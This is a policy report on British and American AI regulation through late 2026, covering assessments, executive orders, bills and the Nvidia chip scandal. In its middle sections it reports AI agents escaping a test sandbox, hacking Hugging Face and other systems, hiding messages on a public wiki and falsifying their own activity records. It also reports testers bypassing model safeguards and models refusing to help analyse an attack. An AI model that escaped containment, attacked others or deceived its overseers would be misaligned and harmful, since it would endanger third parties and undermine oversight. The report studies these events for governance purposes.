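In its June 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won the election the next month. Eighteen months after the promise, the government had still not introduced a bill, according to *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a LabourList opinion article that attributed the delay to competing priorities.

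The article went further than the manifesto and called for a law against pursuing superintelligence (AI smarter than humans), with the institute as the regulator. In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties supported a campaign for stricter rules, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The department responsible for AI replied that existing rules covered the technology. Neither Keir Starmer's government nor that of Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, agreed to ban superintelligence.

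Ministers preferred to regulate AI at the "point of use", so that a medical regulator, for example, oversees AI in hospitals, but nobody licenses the underlying model. When a parliamentarian asked in July 2025 whether the institute would receive statutory powers, Clark defended this approach for the government and announced no new powers (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). The approach makes sense for an unreliable diagnostic tool, but it does much less about a model that becomes dangerous inside the developer's offices, before any hospital or bank has used it.

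The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was an example of this kind of danger. In a September letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked AI minister Kanishka Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

On 12 October the government announced a set of security measures, which the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes. The most concrete was to extend two pilot projects in which frontier models had helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems. The other measures were mostly plans to make plans. Officials would:

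- explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to cover AI risks including loss of control;
- look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses;
- work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which might spread faster than other emergencies.

Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks, but he had no power to stop them. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and argued that laws alone achieve little. He gave the example of nineteenth-century factories, where Parliament's laws against the worst conditions of child labour had little effect until the government appointed four inspectors in 1833.

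When Parliament created factory inspectors in 1833, the same act gave them the power to enter factories and prosecute the owners. Britain's AI Security Institute has over a hundred technical experts, but it has no power to enter an AI company's premises or demand its records.

### The letter of November 2026

The institute gave its strongest public warning in a four-page letter to Burnham dated 29 November 2026. Its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and the government published it on 30 November (AI Security Institute (2026) is the official copy). They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this main conclusion to a parliamentary committee.

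The directors were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and the directors thought full self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If each model speeds up work on the next, people have less time to check each one. The directors also warned that signs of self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

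They were firmer about safety research, writing that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these will be adequate for much more capable systems. This lack of evidence does not prove that the techniques will fail. But American drug companies must show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it, and nobody in Britain has to do the same for a frontier model.

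Burnham responded on 30 November, when he told the committee that the world was near a tipping point. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, a group of senior ministers that he would chair himself. He also proposed four principles, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* calls guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
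- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" along these lines when Britain hosts its summit. The summit is due on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, almost a year after the letter. At the recent rate, AI time horizons would grow about eightfold in that time. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit. The institute was to publish proposed technical standards before the G20's December 2026 meeting in Miami.

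The United States could block the compact, because the G20 works by consensus, or sign it and do nothing, because G20 agreements are not legally binding. When Burnham promoted a single set of global AI principles at the United Nations in September, Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

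Britain could turn much of this into domestic law without the G20. Illinois has already passed a law requiring published safety plans, incident reports and independent audits, which roughly match the second and third principles. But the only bill in Downing Street's announcement was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services such as hospitals and water companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours and extend cyber security rules to data centres. It would protect possible victims of AI misuse but place no safety duties on the companies that train frontier models. The government had also put another £500 million in the Budget for cyber defence and AI testing.

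The letter was probably not the only reason for Burnham's response. A cyberattack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week, and he said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. Burnham had been much milder in September, when Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of a species-ending AI disaster within ten years above 10 percent. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that he agreed AI posed risks to national security but added that it could also help keep people safe. Because the letter and the attack came within days of each other, it is unclear which did more to change his tone.

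The table pairs each assessment with what governments did next. The order of events does not prove that one caused the other.

| Assessment | Main finding | What followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" is possible | Seoul safety pledges by sixteen companies | 6½ months |
| Gladstone AI for the State Department, March 2024 | A possible threat to human survival | No limits on training; Trump revoked the reporting order | 10 months |
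| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Serious risks, with wide disagreement about loss of control | Paris summit, whose declaration the US and Britain refused to sign | 12 days |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Tests before release can mislead | New Delhi declaration with voluntary commitments | About 2 weeks |
| AI Security Institute letter, November 2026 | Capabilities could outrun oversight | British cabinet committee and four principles; compact sought for November 2027 | 1 day, then a year |

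### Why assessments do not bind

An assessor's findings have legal force only if a statute provides it. When the AI Security Institute finds a dangerous skill in a model, it can tell the developer and ministers, but either can ignore the finding. In an April 2026 answer to Parliament, Narayan described the institute's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions.

Ministers have no legal duty to reply to the institute's findings or act on them. In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. AI models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025. The report was "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest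 picture yet*. Making no recommendations helps the institute look neutral, but leaves ministers with no specific proposal to accept or refuse. When the institute later reported on the cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, ministers wrote an open letter urging company boards to take cyber security seriously, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

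Parliament can press for answers but has struggled to get them from the institute. In September 2026, Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had left his committee's July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when members would be away.

Honest scientists state their uncertainty, which makes their findings easy to set aside. The sentence that Burnham read out gives no probability, and "could advance faster" would be true whether the chance was 5 percent or 60. Ministers can therefore quote the danger to argue for a law or the uncertainty to argue for waiting. British intelligence analysts reduce this problem with a standard scale that defines "likely", for example, as a chance of roughly 55 to 75 percent. A similar scale for AI would show how worried the directors were, though it would not remove the uncertainty.

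The institute also depends on developers for its evidence. Narayan (2025) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that it tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with them. When a parliamentarian asked which companies had given it early access, Narayan (2026) would not give a "running commentary" in a second answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell when a company has refused access.

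One refusal became public. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute access, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a US official calling this the policy for every new frontier model. De Zoete pointed out that the institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and credited its "trusted relationships" with developers. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest generation of models again, after working with the companies and the US government.

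A British law might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 for testing. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering this one only to selected American organisations. A legal right to test would work best for models that companies want to sell to British customers.

Responsibility is also split within the British government. Narayan works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department, the National Cyber Security Centre deals with cyberattacks, and separate regulators oversee AI in their own industries. A reorganisation in July 2026 added to the confusion. Byrne had to ask the new business department what its remit and budget were, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). Burnham's cabinet committee could help by settling disputes between departments, but it cannot give them powers over developers that Parliament has not granted.

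### The case for assessment without law

Much of the assessments' effect was outside the statutes that followed them. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul became common practice, and in September 2025, less than two years after Bletchley, California made them compulsory for the largest developers. The summits were not the only cause, since Anthropic had published its first framework before Bletchley, but they led governments to expect one from every leading company.

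The British institute has also helped developers improve some safeguards by finding ways around them and reporting what it found. Its testers needed only minutes to find a general method of bypassing one model's safety rules, but several hours to find one for a later generation. The developers made much of that improvement themselves, and the testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tried. Voluntary access probably helps this testing, because a company may show more to an adviser than to an inspector who can fine it.

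The AI Security Institute would also be valuable if Parliament did pass a law. In its report, the institute describes itself as the largest government team working on AI safety and security, so a new regulator would not have to recruit all its experts during an emergency. The United States, whose institute has one-eighth the budget, would have to recruit many more.

Waiting can also be a reasonable response to deep uncertainty. A British bill drafted in 2024 might have focused on chatbots' answers to users and barely covered agents that break into other companies' computers. The EU's first proposal placed duties on the wrong companies, and Britain has avoided having to fix a similar mistake.

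This argument is much stronger against detailed technical limits than against a legal right to test models and receive incident reports. Officials have reason to want early evidence even when they don't know which danger is coming, and such a right would reduce the uncertainty that ministers give as a reason to wait. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, called in December 2026 for independent evaluators to have access to AI updates before release, according to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026). The institute already had that access to some models, but only as long as the companies and Washington allowed it.

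## Did the AI incidents of 2026 move governments?

In February 2026 the White House told the majority leader of Utah's state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's modest AI safety bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, died in the senate. In June the same administration forced two frontier models offline. The events that led to this change, and what followed over the next six months, are the best test so far of whether AI incidents work as focusing events.

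### Mythos and the June order

In April, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Its release does not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it harmed nobody and the attacks officials feared could have struck almost anywhere. Yet *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) dates the shift in President Trump's hands-off policy to the release of Mythos. Until then his advisers had been sceptical at best. David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fearmongering".

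The warning probably worked because it reached people whose job was to worry about that danger. They could take it seriously without accepting a theory about machines escaping human control. Security agencies already had staff, money and a legal duty to deal with cyberattacks. The heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA both voiced concern about the new models, and financial regulators feared for the banks.

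In early June, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to strengthen their networks against AI-powered attacks and to build a classified process for testing frontier models' capabilities. The order invited developers to give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. It explicitly did not authorise a "mandatory government licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so companies could decline.

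### Two weeks offline

The government soon went further than the order. Amazon had found a way around the cyber safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos, and the government responded by imposing export controls on both models. Anthropic then disabled them for everyone, including its own employees. Under American export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, so a company that cannot check every user's nationality has little choice but to cut off all users.

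The government lifted the controls two weeks later. By then Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help develop a common scale for grading "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The episode was shorter than the three weeks the Transportation Security Administration took to issue its first order after the Colonial Pipeline attack. The government acted without a legislative vote or a new agency rule.

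The same episode shows that this kind of standing authority lacks safeguards. Developers had no published standard for how serious a flaw must be before the government pulls a model. Anthropic's promise to help write a grading scale suggests that officials had none when they acted. Under a 2018 statute, the Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that it needs an export licence, without consulting the public. The statute exempts such decisions from most of the court review that companies can seek against other agencies. A company could still challenge an order as unconstitutional, but the lawsuit would probably outlast a two-week ban. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that export controls already serve as a kill switch for frontier models, with serious due-process problems.

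A power like this also makes informal requests harder to refuse. Around the same time, OpenAI said the government had asked it to hold back the release of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The company agreed, and made the model widely available on 9 July after talks about its safeguards. Officials continued to deny that they were running a licensing system, but developers now had good reason to seek approval before a release, without knowing what they would need to do to get it.

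The June order and the talks over Sol both focused on public release. They left out what companies did with their models internally, which is where the year's most important incident took place.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills escaped their isolated test system and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test, and no human had told them to attack anyone.

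The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, running with weaker safeguards than the public version, and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, places the first attempts to escape around 9 July, the day Sol became widely available, and the attack between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found evidence of the escape on 18 or 19 July and announced it on 21 July. The paper calls the incident the first known case in which an AI system, acting against its developer's intentions, chose a target and carried out an attack from start to finish.

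This attack was sudden and rare, and it had an identifiable victim, so it is much closer to a textbook focusing event than Mythos was. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded by thanking OpenAI and calling the episode "quite mind-blowing", and neither company asked for regulation. Hugging Face had some repairs to make, but there were no grieving families as there were after the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937.

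Responses to the attack also pointed to opposite remedies. Delangue told Fortune that American models had refused to help analyse the intrusion, because studying an attack looks much like preparing one, so his company used a Chinese model instead. He concluded that defenders need open models without restrictions. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted American policy to support such models, whereas Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict them and to take on more of the work of defending companies. As with the school shootings that DeLeo and colleagues discuss, an incident can draw wide attention without producing agreement on a response.

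*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, describes several of the incidents that came to light over the next two months. OpenAI's agents had also broken into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal and used a German wiki as a hidden message board. Anthropic disclosed four cases of its Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, and Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. If accumulated experience opens policy windows more often than single events do, this series should have mattered more than any one attack. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge had made a similar argument in July. He thought the Hugging Face attack might not lead to regulation on its own, but that coming months after Mythos, it gave officials enough evidence to see a trend.

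### Did OpenAI have to tell anyone?

OpenAI told the public within about three days of finding the evidence, though American law probably did not require it to tell anyone. Covino and colleagues note that there is no federal duty to report incidents involving internal models. Of the three state laws on frontier AI, only California's had taken effect.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the attack against the three states' shared definition of a critical safety incident. Because nobody was hurt, only the category for models that deceive their developer could apply.

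In July it was doubtful that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew whether they had hidden their actions. The evidence of deception looks stronger now. According to LawAI, about 1,200 agents were involved, around 700 joined the attack, and some falsified the records of their own activity. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. That was arguably true, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Although the attack may make a catastrophe easier to imagine, it injured nobody and cost little, which is far from what the laws count as one.

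Arnold and Llerena object that this arrangement is backwards, because a report is supposed to produce the information needed to judge the risk. They have a good point, since a developer that doesn't know whether an incident raises the risk of catastrophe has the most useful thing to report and the least clear duty to report it. Even a mandatory report to California could have been very short, giving the date, the reason the incident qualified, whether it involved internal use and a brief description. OpenAI released its statement voluntarily and sooner than the law's normal 15-day deadline, but another company might say nothing.

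European law gave OpenAI a stronger reason to report, and the company did inform the EU's AI Office. It is less certain that it had to. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", but legislators defined that term for AI systems with a particular use, before they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition covers deaths and serious damage to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Only damage to property could plausibly apply to OpenAI's case, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

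The European Commission's guidelines fill this gap by treating a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, though OpenAI had signed the voluntary Code of Practice, which contains similar wording. The Act also mainly covers models on the EU market, and the unreleased model that did most of the damage was not on it. Sol's involvement made it much easier to argue for reporting. If an unreleased model carried out an attack alone, the AI Office might have no clear right to be told about it.

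Other incidents suggest that companies can read these duties narrowly. LawAI reports that OpenAI did not tell the AI Office that its agents had flooded a public software registry in May with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company has not said whether it reported the break-in at the Australian portal.

Criminal law is no simpler. Prosecutors could charge Robert Tappan Morris over the 1988 worm because he had written and released it himself. When an AI agent breaks into a system, a court would have to decide whose intent counts and whether a company is responsible for an intrusion it did not want. LawAI's lawyers think prosecutors have a reasonable but untested case under the main American computer crime law, but they want Congress to extend the law to developers whose recklessness leads to a break-in.

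The California governor's office responded to the Hugging Face attack with Executive Order N-9-26, which tells state agencies to recommend changes to the reporting law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers cases like the attack. The stricter definition still needs legislation. LawAI proposes a list of observable events that developers would have to report even if nobody was hurt, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or attacking another computer system by itself. It also wants the state to be able to demand records and investigate.

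### Two bills in two days

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills on frontier AI. At least the more important bill was not the quick reaction that the dates suggest.

The FRONTIER Act came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would apply to developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the state laws. These developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept reviews by independent, government-licensed organisations. Duties would increase with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The commerce secretary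 could also suspend a company's work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that this emergency power would extend to internal use. California's law requires developers to report on their internal use of models but gives officials no express power to stop it.

Obernolte and Trahan had published an earlier version on 4 June, five weeks before the attack. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes it as a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which ranged from research funding to teacher training. The draft might have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill, so its authors divided it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte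 called it "a long time in the making" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*. The attack therefore drew attention to the bill but did not prompt it.

It is harder to tell when work on the AI Kill Switch Act began. Klonick says Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled it the day after OpenAI's announcement. It would cover companies with $500 million in AI revenue and models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. These companies would have to report safety incidents and be able to shut down, slow or suspend their systems. Penalties could reach $20 million a day, twenty times California's maximum for a whole violation. The homeland security secretary could also order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Legislators seldom settle details like these overnight, so the sponsors had probably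 been working on the bill before they heard about the attack.

Pre-emption of state laws, which had divided earlier debates, became an issue again almost at once. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the June draft did too little about advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the draft's three-year freeze on state laws. The FRONTIER Act kept a version of pre-emption, barring states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. According to Trahan's office, federal rules would replace the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

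By 17 September none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act had not yet had a hearing. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill that could get a vote in December. The House was about to recess until after the elections. Sam Liccardo of California and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards, but Johnson had said a few days earlier that AI legislation could not be rushed.

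Lawmakers still kept making new proposals. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and on 9 September two House members announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, citing the Hugging Face attack. The bill would ask the government's standards institute to write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Perhaps more significant politically, the Republican Senate majority leader, John Thune, was reworking a 2023 safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican Ted Cruz, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Drafts reportedly made companies legally responsible for reducing the harms their models cause.

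### Is the hype producing the wrong fixes?

Klonick, a law professor, accepts that the attack was serious but thinks Congress took the wrong lesson from it. OpenAI presented the incident as a case of models so capable and determined that they broke out. She says the apology also served as an advertisement while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. Klonick argues that OpenAI had turned off safeguards, built a poor container and exposed another company to harm. "Congress should regulate the door," she writes, by which she means incident reporting, independent audits of testing practices, security standards for internal tests and liability for damage to third parties.

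Her criticism of the kill switch is persuasive, and the dates strengthen it. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI found evidence of the escape five or six days later. A kill switch would not have helped during the attack, because nobody at OpenAI knew it was happening. Congress would have done more about this incident by requiring companies to monitor their own tests closely. A kill switch might still help in a longer attack, or in one that a victim quickly traced to its source.

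Klonick is less convincing about the cause. She was writing in July, before outsiders knew how many agents had taken part or that some had falsified their records. A locked door is a poor comparison for containing agents that search for unknown flaws and then hide what they did. Similar incidents at Anthropic and Google also make it harder to blame one badly run laboratory, although they would be consistent with carelessness across the industry. Carelessness and growing model capability are compatible explanations, because weak containment matters more as models get better at exploiting it.

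Congress also considered less dramatic remedies. The FRONTIER Act contains two of Klonick's four proposals, reporting and audits, and even the AI Kill Switch Act includes a reporting duty. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a bill that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers and operators. Of all the proposals, the ban on superintelligence depends most on the frightening version of events, and it had little chance of becoming law under Trump.

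Klonick also worries that a badly chosen rule will be hard to replace. She compares it to the cookie notices on European websites, which have survived for years even though almost nobody likes them. Romano makes the same argument about crisis laws. It is a good reason to prefer duties that produce information, such as reporting, because legislators can correct a reporting rule as they learn from the reports.

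### Pledges and a new task force

On 12 September, before Congress had imposed any restraint on the industry, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Two days later Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

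Yet on 29 September he and six chief executives signed the voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord left room for later regulation, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says it relied mainly on measures the companies would carry out themselves. The White House had already been considering a similar approach. Before anyone outside OpenAI knew who had attacked Hugging Face, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a plan for an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves. Federal law backs that authority's power to fine and expel its members, but the accord has no such backing.

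On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Such a body can coordinate agencies or draft proposals, but it cannot place new duties on private companies unless a statute already allows them.

The autumn response was therefore legally weaker than the June one, even though an attack had happened in between. In June the government was dealing with a particular model and a known flaw, and an export law seemed to apply. By September it was dealing with the general problem of how companies test and supervise their own agents, which no agency had an obvious power to regulate.

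### What voters asked for

Public opinion already favoured caution. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI had been developing "too fast". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress.

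Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. The size of the number supports them, but the question combined two subjects. A voter angry about electricity bills and another afraid of losing control of AI would give the same answer. Voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that concern about electricity bills was more widespread. Congress seems to have drawn the same conclusion. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from energy costs linked to data centres. Because a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, most of the swing would probably have happened without AI.

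The new majority can hold hearings and demand documents without anyone's permission. Passing a law is harder:

- in the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so all 56 Democrats would need four Republicans;
- to override a veto in the House, which takes 290 votes if every member takes part, 259 Democrats would need 31 Republicans;
- to override it in the Senate, which takes 67, they would need 11 Republicans.

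A federal safety law before 2029 therefore depends on either Trump's signature or many Republicans in Congress defying him. There were some signs that Republican support was growing. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House had more than two dozen members, with a Republican among its three leaders. The caucus plans to assess the causes of AI failures quickly and advise Congress. The government has had no obvious body to do this since it dismissed the members of its Cyber Safety Review Board.

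Disagreements over which committee should handle AI could also cause delay. Some Democrats wanted a special committee on AI, but incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction, as Baumgartner and Jones's account of policy monopolies would predict.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. The new version would replace only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, so states could keep or pass stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports this as a setback for technology companies, which had wanted a single national standard. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require developers to disclose their use of AI to build better AI and let auditors examine it. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead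 without him. The bill was written to win Republican votes, but the changes made it more attractive to Democrats, which helps its chances in the House and may make the president less likely to sign it.

### The Nvidia affair

In 2026 Congress moved fastest in response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that was unrelated to any dangerous model. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping China obtain restricted chips. Huang acknowledged an affair with the former executive on 8 November, though he has testified that he never believed she was a spy. He resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11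 days later after Trump lobbied the directors.

Attention soon shifted from Huang to export policy. Licensing records released on 19 November showed that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, though none had shipped by then. On 1 December, during almost 12 hours of private questioning, Huang conceded that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Two days later he testified before the Senate Banking Committee.

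On the day of that hearing, the committee's chairman approved adding three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. He was the last legislator whose consent the bills needed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months and stop Chinese firms from using them remotely. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable, and the Match Act would tighten controls on the machines that make chips. None of the three was law by 4 December, because both chambers still had to pass the defence bill. They have passed one every year for about half a century.

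That approval came only 35 days after the first newspaper report. More than four months after the House science and safety bills became public, AP still found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final AI law should include.

The scandal fits Kingdon's model almost perfectly. The proposals were ready. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that a House committee had approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January. Legislators could attach it to the defence bill, which was almost certain to pass. The politics had also changed, because Republican leaders wanted to write the terms before Democrats took over the following January. And Nvidia, which had helped remove a similar measure from the previous year's defence bill, had lost the credibility it needed to do so again.

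Rivalry with China is usually an argument against safety rules, but it helped these bills. The bills may slow Chinese developers or, as Huang argued, give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected market to improve in. They do not address how American companies test their agents.

### What the incidents changed

The table sorts the main American responses by legal type and shows which began before 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

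| Type | Response | Does it bind AI developers? | Under way before 21 July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal safety statute | None by 4 December | | |
| Order | June executive order on model testing | No, companies may decline | Yes, it followed Mythos |
| Order | Export controls on Mythos and Fable | Yes, for about two weeks | Yes |
| Order | California's Executive Order N-9-26 | No, it asks agencies to recommend changes | No |
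| Order | Super Intelligence Force | No | No |
| Voluntary pledge | White House accord | No | Partly, officials were considering self-regulation |
| Unpassed bill | FRONTIER Act | It would | Yes, in the draft of 4 June |
| Unpassed bill | AI Kill Switch Act | It would | Probably |
| Unpassed bill | Stop Rogue AI Act | No, it asks for guidelines | No |
| Unpassed bill | Ban on superintelligence | It would | Its sponsors announced it in September |
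| Unpassed bills | Three chip-export bills | No, they mainly restrict sellers of chips and equipment | Yes |

Only the California order and the Stop Rogue AI Act have a clear link to the Hugging Face attack, because the politicians behind them referred to it. The attack may also have influenced the additions to the FRONTIER Act, since a duty to report more incidents is an obvious response to one that fell outside the existing laws. But Trahan revised the bill after her party had won both chambers, and that win gave her room to ask for more even without the attack.

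The attack's effect on what politicians thought possible is harder to measure. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that a bipartisan bill as serious as the FRONTIER Act would have been a "pipe dream" not long before. He was describing a change over several months, so Mythos and the June suspension also contributed.

The most forceful American action against a developer followed a flaw that had caused no known harm, while the first publicly known autonomous attack on a real company led mainly to proposals and promises. This fits poorly with a simple version of focusing-event theory, in which more harm brings more action. It fits better with evidence from earlier technologies that governments act quickly where an agency already has a suitable power. Birkland's findings on earthquakes and hurricanes also help explain the difference. When Mythos appeared, cyber officials were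 an organised group with their own programme, but nobody in the federal government had the same responsibility for what happens inside an AI laboratory.

It is too early to say the attack failed to produce a law. By 4 December, four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's announcement. The US Congress passed the 1938 drug law about eight months after the sulfanilamide deaths, and the cyber incident-reporting law ten months after the Colonial Pipeline attack. But the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would then have to reintroduce it and take it through committee again as memories of the attack fade.

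## When is it right to wait for evidence?

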